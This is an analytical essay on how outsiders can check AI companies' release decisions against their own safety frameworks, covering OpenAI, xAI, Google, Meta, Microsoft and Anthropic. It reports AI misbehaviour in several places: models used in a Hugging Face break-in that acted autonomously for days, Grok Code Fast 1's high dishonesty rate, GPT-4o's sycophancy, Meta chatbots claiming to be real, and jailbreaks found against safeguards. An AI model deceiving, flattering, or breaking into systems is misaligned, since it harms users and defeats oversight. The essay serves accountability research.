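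X's statement covered the Grok account on X, but Grok is also available in other forms, so a tester would have to check each of them. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found such images still on the platform. This is evidence that the images were poorly removed. Showing that the new safeguards had also failed would require images that Grok generated after the pledge.

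Ofcom announced that it would audit X and Grok in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices under its own control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026). This brings the test close to ordinary use, and Ofcom can combine the results with information that the company must supply by law. On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The narrowing was not a finding that X had broken the law, since Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* describes a provisional notice as a later step if the evidence supports one. The UK's Information Commissioner opened a separate investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a note by the law firm CMS.

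The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. EU law requires X to assess the risks its services create, and Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports had assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If that is right, X's assessment failed because it left out the product that caused the harm, regardless of the tests or thresholds it used.

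An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. The ban should make future tests easier to interpret than the hiring example, because a tester who finds a prohibited function doesn't have to argue about how large a gap is acceptable.

The images show that Grok's safeguards were inadequate, but they don't show how xAI came to release it that way. Vergnolle writes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built". If xAI removed them, somebody probably decided to accept the risk. If it never built them, there may have been no requirement to do so, or no test that would have revealed the need. Outsiders would need records of the release decision to tell which happened.

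## Checking individual release decisions against company rules

Outsiders could not tell from Grok's sexualized images whether xAI had removed a safeguard or never required one. Internal records would show which, but outsiders rarely get them. They can compare what a company did on the day of a release with what its rules required that day, since evidence of both is often public.

### The method

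A reviewer can check a release in four steps:

1. Find the version of the rules in force on the release date. A later version can neither excuse the release nor condemn it.
2. List what that version required for this kind of product, including any conditions.
3. Collect the model card and other dated statements, such as blog posts and replies to journalists. What people wrote about a rule before a dispute is usually better evidence of its meaning than what they wrote afterward.
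4. Mark each requirement as met, unmet or impossible to judge.

In the last step, reviewers need a firm rule for handling missing information. Suppose a company promises to test its hiring tool for equal error rates, and the model card doesn't mention the test. The team may have run it anyway, so the reviewer can't tell whether the company kept its promise. If the company had promised to publish the result, the omission would mean it broke the promise.

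### The requirements for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software, on February 5, 2026. The April 15, 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework was in force at the time. Its Frontier Governance Framework didn't appear until May 2026, so it doesn't apply to this check.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first release the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three of OpenAI's tests for signs of this capability. In the test on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was High but couldn't rule it out,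 so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

| What the framework required at High | What OpenAI reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls that meet its High standard | Access limits, monitoring and security teams, described in general terms | Impossible to judge |
| Safeguards against misuse before outside release | Refusal training, automatic monitoring and identity checks for some users | Safeguards in place, but impossible to judge whether they were sufficient |
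| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI considered inadequate for this purpose | Unmet on one reading, not required on the other |
| Contributions to better cyberdefense | A free security tool for some open-source projects, among other measures | Met |
| Publication of the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for release | A detailed system card on the day of release | Met |

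The High rating coincided with visible limits on the release. According to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, but OpenAI delayed the full access that would let developers automate it at scale and reserved the most sensitive security uses for vetted professionals.

The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on every request in a test set) and found six. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 hours to build one that got prohibited answers to 78% of test requests, with up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided that the six were no reason to block the release, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps. A reader can't call that decision a breach, though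 they may find it too relaxed, because the framework sets no limit on the number of jailbreaks.

### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Safeguards against misalignment protect people from the model itself, for instance if it deceives its developers or sabotages their research. In the framework's table of requirements, OpenAI lists these safeguards, without further condition, for any model with High cybersecurity capability in "large-scale internal deployment".

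OpenAI was already running a large system to monitor its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, but the system reviewed the model's actions after the fact, so it couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this fell short of what a Safeguards Report, the internal document that justifies a set of protections, would need for internal use. In the same section, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

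Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog that logs changes to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the watchdog had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

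Some of the framework's wording supports OpenAI's reading. The text next to the disputed entry says that the danger of a model bypassing OpenAI's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Another table lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is already rated High.

However, another passage in the framework lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one argument a company could make to show that its protections against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have argued in a Safeguards Report, with evidence, that the model lacked this capability, instead of treating the lack as a reason not to need a report.

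Outside readers mostly sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's article presenting the Midas Project's own findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The most useful reading is Zach Stein-Perlman's, because he wrote it ten months before the dispute, when he had no release to attack or defend. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, he tentatively read the text as the Midas Project later did, writing that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

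Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and OpenAI said it had no robust test for that. The outside evidence was mixed:

- The security company Irregular found that the model completed none of its multi-stage attack scenarios and often lost track when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the High rating a conservative choice.
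- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still making progress on hard security tasks after tens of hours of analysis.
- The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. The framework didn't forbid this, but applying the more cautious standard to both would probably have led OpenAI to require the safeguards.

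The Midas Project's reading of the text is better, but not by enough to make this a clear breach. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by revising the framework before the release, as the Midas Project argued. The disputed requirement also applies to internal use, so the relevant date is when large-scale use by staff began. OpenAI hasn't published that date.

California has announced no finding or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Its subpoena to OpenAI in late September was part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

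California sued OpenAI in November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. Its first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so the case might still come to involve SB 53. Nobody with the power to decide has yet said which reading of the framework is right.

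### The dispute over the Critical threshold

A second dispute over the same framework followed in July 2026. Several safety experts said that the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in appeared to have reached Critical, the threshold above High (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

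A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the July models met this criterion on a plain reading, but he acknowledged that the flaws they used might not have been severe enough. The framework doesn't define "many" or "hardened". A model can also reach Critical by carrying out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, a criterion that is similarly open to interpretation.

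OpenAI didn't answer the question when Fortune asked. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Sol was one of the two models in the July incident. The statement doesn't name the other, a more capable, unreleased model. Without that model's assessment, an outsider can't judge whether OpenAI should have halted its development.

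The July incident also weakened OpenAI's February defense, at least for its newer models. Those models had reportedly worked independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had rated Sol as High. The misalignment safeguards would then apply under OpenAI's own reading of the framework. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal use and major training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. This is evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show which of the missing checks the framework required.

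The public has come closest to seeing the "halt" rule in use with Astra, the later model for which OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The halt was not complete, because some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. This would satisfy the rule if those controls met the Critical standard, but OpenAI didn't say whether they did. OpenAI had also predicted in its April 2025 framework that an update would come before any model reached Critical, but on August 18 the update was still only planned.

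### A numerical limit at xAI

A numeric limit leaves less room to dispute whether a release broke the company's rules. In August 2025, xAI published a 50% limit for dishonesty on the MASK test. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

As Gallagher describes it, the rule had no exception for coding models, so the requirement was unmet. xAI could fairly argue that users learn little about a coding tool from a test built around conversation, which is a reason to have written an exception into the rule before the release. Gallagher adds that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. The case against xAI is stronger than the one against GPT-5.3-Codex because both the limit and the result are public,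 and the company disputes only whether the limit applied.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, but did not publish the model card, which was supposed to describe how Google had tested the model, until 22 days later, on April 16. In 2023, Google had committed to the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases within the scope of the commitments. Google told TechCrunch that the March release was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

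The reviewer has to decide whether an experimental release counts as public. Many people could use the model, so the ordinary meaning of "public" favors the critics. But the commitment set no deadline, and Google did publish a model card. The fairest conclusion is that Google met the promise late, or on time if the promise covered only finished products. The case doesn't show whether the tests took place or were any good. Requiring the card on the first day anyone outside the company can use the model would remove most of the doubt.

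Companies can also avoid new paperwork by treating a model as an update to an existing one. On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires a new evaluation after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for one, Google first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said that it had run additional tests. A week after the release, Google published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on it all along. Google's statements neither confirm this nor rule it out, and outsiders can't judge whether the additional tests met the framework without seeing the results.

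### How a GPT-4o update passed its release review

The most detailed public account of a failed release review is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which OpenAI describes its own review of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including bad ideas.

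The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users who received it in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with a model before launch to see how it behaves, said the update felt slightly off. None of them specifically reported sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

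OpenAI thinks the problem came partly from training, where it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and the trial measured roughly the same preference, so it was poorly suited to detecting the problem. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later.

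OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, already told them not to be sycophantic. OpenAI failed to apply this rule to the release because nobody measured whether the model followed it. The release process was also weak because expert testers could raise a concern but couldn't stop the launch. The update clearly departed from the Model Spec, but there is no sign that staff skipped a step in the review.

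Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a launch even when quantitative results were good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, offer users an optional early trial, and announce updates more clearly. OpenAI's account is more credible than most company statements because the company admits a bad decision and explains who had doubts. But OpenAI chose what to include, and outsiders can't see whether a tester's concern has stopped a launch since then.

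### Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition

The same method works for cases of restraint, such as Microsoft's 2022 decision to retire the emotion, gender and age features of its face software. New customers lost access on June 21, the day of the announcement, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained the decision in *Microsoft’s framework for building AI systems responsibly* (2022).

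She linked it to the new version of the Responsible AI Standard, which required an AI system to be a suitable solution to its intended problem. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists don't agree on what "emotions" are, and that a facial expression may mean different things in different places and groups. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have solved these problems, because it would still have been measuring the wrong thing.

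This is unusually good evidence that a written standard affected a product, because Microsoft named the requirement, the features and the dates. But Microsoft might have dropped the features anyway, since it had faced outside criticism over face analysis for years. It had also sold the features for years before the new Standard, and it kept some of the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. That exception is fairly consistent with the requirement, which concerns what a system is for.

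### Anthropic restricts its Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave selected organizations access to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict the release.

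A reviewer therefore has no requirement to mark as met. Anthropic chose to show restraint, but it was also free to release the model widely. The decision is better evidence of the company's judgment at that time than of its framework. Anthropic may also have had other motives, since limiting access saves scarce computing power and attracts publicity.

By November, Anthropic had turned the restriction into a regular arrangement. It sells one underlying model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which organizations in those fields must apply to use. Outsiders can check that Mythos isn't on general sale and can test Fable's safeguards, but the arrangement also depends on how carefully Anthropic screens applicants, which they can't see.

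### What a collection of cases can show

A single well-documented case can establish that something happened, but not how often it happens, because cases become public for reasons that have little to do with how common such events are. The GPT-4o update shows one way a company can set aside a correct suspicion because of good test results, and Grok Code Fast 1 shows that a company will release a model that misses a numerical threshold the company itself set.

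Suppose AI companies make 200 release decisions in a year. They break their own rules in 6 and refuse or delay 20 products because of those rules. Watchdogs discover 4 of the breaches, and companies announce 2 of the refusals. Anyone who collects the public cases will find twice as many breaches as refusals, although refusals were more than three times as common. Public cases can also overrepresent refusals, since a company may announce its refusals and keep its breaches secret.

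A reviewer can better estimate how often a company follows its rules by choosing the releases in advance and checking the same requirement in all of them. The Midas Project did something similar in September 2026. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three major releases since that commitment, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, came with a published tier. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied with SB 53, and pointed to its system cards and its Preparedness Framework.

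The rate is three out of three, from a sample of only three, and anyone can confirm it by reading the cards. It covers only what OpenAI published, and the company may have assigned the tiers privately. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so the published results can't fully replace the missing ones.

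## Evidence from employees, leaked documents and lawsuits

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned unpublished risk tiers to its three new models, but people who worked on the releases can. In the hiring example, outsiders see a fairness principle and a launch, while an insider might know that the test found a gap of 6 points, that the reviewing officer objected, and that the head of product signed because a customer was waiting. Evidence from insiders can show who had the authority to decide, what the company gave up to meet a launch date and which objections it overruled. It reaches the public through interviews, leaks and lawsuits, and in each case somebody has chosen what to disclose.

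### What responsible-AI staff tell researchers

For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organizations. Most described companies that reacted to ethical problems instead of preventing them. *Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article based on the same research, reports that companies acted mainly because they feared reputational harm or compliance trouble. The interviewers blamed this partly on the lack of agreed metrics for staff to show that their work had succeeded.

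For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people, mostly staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These staff struggled to get attention for their work in companies organized around product launches. Managers set numerical goals, which suited growth better than fairness, and frequent reorganizations separated ethics staff from engineers they had learned to work with. People who raised problems often took a personal risk. Ali and her colleagues saw this as decoupling, meaning a gap between a company's stated policies and its practices. The study predates California's SB 53 and most frontier safety frameworks, so it is more useful for identifying obstacles to look for than for describing how companies work today.

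The more recent *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assessed a multinational with more than 50 business units, with the company's cooperation. Four of the nine authors work at Stanford and five at the luxury group LVMH. The multinational had a charter of principles, including fairness and privacy, that formally applied to every unit, but headquarters was still working out how to check compliance. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated a model, and others looked only at performance. High-risk projects often had no single route for escalating concerns. If one of these units had built the hiring tool, whether anyone compared its error rates for women and men might have depended on which unit it was.

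The researchers read internal policies and project documents, which few outsiders see, but they had no access to code or system data, and the company chose which algorithms they examined. Company staff also helped write the paper, which may have softened it. But that cooperation probably made people more candid, because the researchers could present the work as a learning exercise instead of an audit.

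Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, interviewed 11 people in Switzerland, nine in responsible-AI roles and two academics who advise companies, then held a workshop with 13 participants. Money problems came up most often, with companies having no budget for responsible AI or underestimating its cost. Responsibility was usually spread across legal, IT and other teams, and top managers took little part. One interviewee speculated that a manager determined to save a project might look for "ways to circumvent such checks".

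Viganò and colleagues found their participants through professional networks, web searches and an open call, so people who already cared about the subject were more likely to take part. Several participants worked for consultancies or a compliance provider, which sell help with the problems these participants described. Eleven interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Why executives answer differently

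Surveys of executives cover many more companies. *The AI Governance Gap*, published in May 2026 by the American Arbitration Association's AAA-ICDR Institute, summarizes the institute's survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at organizations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Of these leaders, 87% said their organizations had formal AI principles or policies, but only 22% said that these worked effectively. Another 56% reported good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% reported a significant gap between policy and practice. While 72% applied their governance rules during development and testing, only 37% did so when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy.

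Executives are hardly more optimistic than practitioners about whether frameworks work, but the two groups disagree about why frameworks fall short. Only 6% of the executives named adequate resources as what most separates effective governance from ineffective governance, the least common answer. The most common, at 68%, was collaboration among legal, technical and business teams.

The leaders and the Swiss practitioners disagree partly because they answered different questions. The leaders compared successful organizations with struggling ones, while the practitioners described obstacles in their own work. A company can have plenty of money and still give its responsible-AI team too little. Executives also see the whole budget, whereas testers see which tests were skipped for lack of time. The two groups' interests may also affect their answers, since executives who approved a framework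 and its funding may prefer to blame the execution, and staff who want a bigger budget may prefer to blame the funding.

Neither group's answers can replace records, and many companies may not have good ones. Only 22% of the leaders were very confident that they could produce enough evidence of their AI governance decisions for a regulator, auditor or court.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

A document written before a dispute is often better evidence than later recollections. On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behavior was acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products, which were open to users aged 13 and over. The Pulitzer Prizes reprint the Reuters articles in *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

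The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and included sample dialogue. A chatbot could also comment on a child's attractiveness, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards permitted false medical information because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". They also permitted a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and did not prohibit a chatbot from telling users that it was a real person.

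According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, and so had its chief ethicist. Yet the standards permitted what the company said its policies prohibited. Meta would have received full marks on a scorecard based only on whether it had detailed internal rules and an ethicist's approval.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the revised document.

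The document included sample dialogue and a specific age limit, so its writers had evidently thought about where to draw the line. Its approval may still have been an honest mistake, because someone who approves 200 pages may not read every example. The published reports don't establish who wrote those passages or whether any of the approvers objected.

Two people who had worked on Meta's AI products told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had scolded product managers in 2024 for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. This account could explain the permissive rules, but it depends on two unnamed sources.

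In March 2025, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real and given him an address. Four months later, Horwitz checked the chatbot and found that it was still suggesting dates. The leak showed what Meta's rules allowed, and the chats showed that the product behaved accordingly, so together they are much stronger evidence than either alone.

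The leak led Meta to change its rules before the story appeared. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), sent to Zuckerberg the day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that the company preserve its records and hand over documents. Within two weeks, 44 attorneys general had cited the standards in a warning to 12 AI companies, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

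Later leaks from Meta concerned advertising rather than AI releases, but they included a written comparison of penalties with revenue, which outsiders rarely see. In a November 2024 document, staff estimated that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads, almost certainly more than any settlement over such ads would cost. Another document anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to. Reuters did choose which documents to describe, but even a selection can show that someone at Meta compared the penalties with the revenue.

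### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents about how Meta reviews new features for risks to privacy, minors and public debate. Until then, human assessors had to approve a change before it could reach billions of users. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including ones with new risks, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review.

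Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts still handled novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. It also said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Katie Harbath, who used to work on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people kept checking it.

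Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, was more worried. He pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Meta also judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. The documents showed that the company was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. A change in these areas could still be "low-risk", such as a trivial change to a feature that teenagers use.

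The 90% figure matters less than how well the questionnaire sorts projects. If 50 of 1,000 launches carry a serious risk and people review 100, perfect sorting would send all 50 to a person. Sorting no better than chance would send about 5 to a person and leave 45 to the automated system. An outsider would need Meta's audit results to know which is closer to what happens. Microsoft also assigns requirements by questionnaire, so the method isn't unusual.

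### What lawsuits add

A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath. Readers still have to distinguish a complaint, which contains one side's allegations, from a document, which shows what somebody wrote at the time, and from a verdict or ruling, which is the only one of the three that is a finding. News reports often mix them.

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over child safety on Facebook and Instagram made part of a release decision public. In November 2025, the state's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, won a dispute over whether the evidence should include chatbot records, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Internal documents from the case became public in January 2026.

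Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to a court filing described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). The broadcaster DZRH, which carried the same report, quotes a February 2024 meeting summary in which Zuckerberg wanted the approach to be "less restrictive than proposed". One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the AI group refused, citing a "Mark decision", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

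These records show an objection, who staff believed had overruled it, and the result. But Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* notes that Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages, so they are second-hand evidence of what he decided. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking, and Stone said the same documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions not be available to younger users. That is a fair reply on explicit content, but it doesn't address the messages about parental controls.

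New Mexico won its case against Meta at trial in March 2026. The jury found 75,000 breaches of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the penalty at $375 million, or $5,000 per breach, according to Fortune (2026). The state's claims covered the safety and design of Meta's platforms in general, so the verdict can't be read as a finding about the chatbot decision.

The states' cases against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed the company in a joint investigation. Florida sued that month, and eight more states filed separate suits on October 14. They allege that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and changes to the product, and some also want limits on self-improving models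 (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had built safeguards for younger users and would keep improving them (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes the most detailed allegations about release decisions. It alleges that OpenAI moved up the 2024 launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, that it replaced months of testing with one week, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If the allegations are true, OpenAI traded safety for an earlier launch date, the kind of decision that public documents do not show. But the complaint's paragraph about Altman cites only a news article that quotes an unnamed employee. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements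 and pleads everything else on "information and belief".

The same allegation can also appear in several places without any new evidence to support it. Florida alleges, citing *The New Yorker*, that Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's lawyers had judged a safety review unnecessary for a new model, and that the general counsel was "confused" about where he got that impression. Elon Musk's lawyer made what appears to be the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo during Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI. An expert witness then discussed it, but only on the assumption that the lawyer would prove it, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, so the outcome doesn't settle whether anyone skipped a review.

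| Claim | Best public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rules allowed romantic chats with children | The standards, which Meta confirmed were genuine | Documented |
| Zuckerberg rejected parental controls for chatbots | Messages between employees | Documented as what staff believed; Meta disputes the overall picture |
| Meta broke New Mexico's consumer law | Jury verdict | Finding, but not about the chatbot decision |
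| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | Florida's complaint and press reports | Allegation |
| OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety | Complaints from nine states | Allegation |

Politics may also affect who sues and how they word the complaint. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Their claims may still be true, and California's Democratic Attorney General sued OpenAI a few weeks later over different conduct. But because elected officials have reasons to write dramatically, the exhibits in a complaint deserve more weight than its wording.

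### Who is free to speak

Contracts help determine which insiders speak publicly. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. Where such agreements exist, the people who speak may be the angriest or those with the least to lose, and outsiders can infer little from the others' silence.

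Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from punishing covered employees for reporting certain dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

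The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, so it would not have protected someone who gave Meta's standards to Reuters. It also wouldn't cover an engineer who discovered that the hiring tool discriminated against women, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws to the government or a supervisor.

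EU protection is broader. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can go to the press if a regulator fails to act on their report, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. They still need a breach to report, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as the hiring tool don't apply until December 2027.

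## Reviews by outsiders whom the company or the law lets in

Companies let some outsiders in to look for themselves, and sometimes the law requires it. These reviewers can examine more than a whistleblower, who can report only what one person happened to see. Their access ranges from a few weeks with an unreleased model to a desk in the company's offices. In most of these arrangements, the company chooses its reviewers.

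The last column of the table refers to the six links between a principle and a release decision.

| Form of access | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication | Links a reviewer can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to a model | Company | Usually the company | Company picks the model and dates, tester picks the methods | Company approves | Test |
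| Commissioned assessment | Company | Company, unless the reviewer declines | Company picks the document or method | Depends on the contract | Test, sometimes threshold |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Company | Company | Company | Certificate is public, audit report usually private | Requirement and person who decides, from samples of records |
| Embedded evaluators | Company | METR and Transluce take no fee | Both sides negotiate | Evaluator, after company redactions | Potentially all six; so far test and threshold |
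| Bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 | Usually the employer or the tool's vendor | Usually the employer or vendor | City rules | Employer posts a summary | Test |
| Inspection by a regulator | The law | The public | Regulator | Regulator, within confidentiality rules | All six |

### Early access and commissioned reviews

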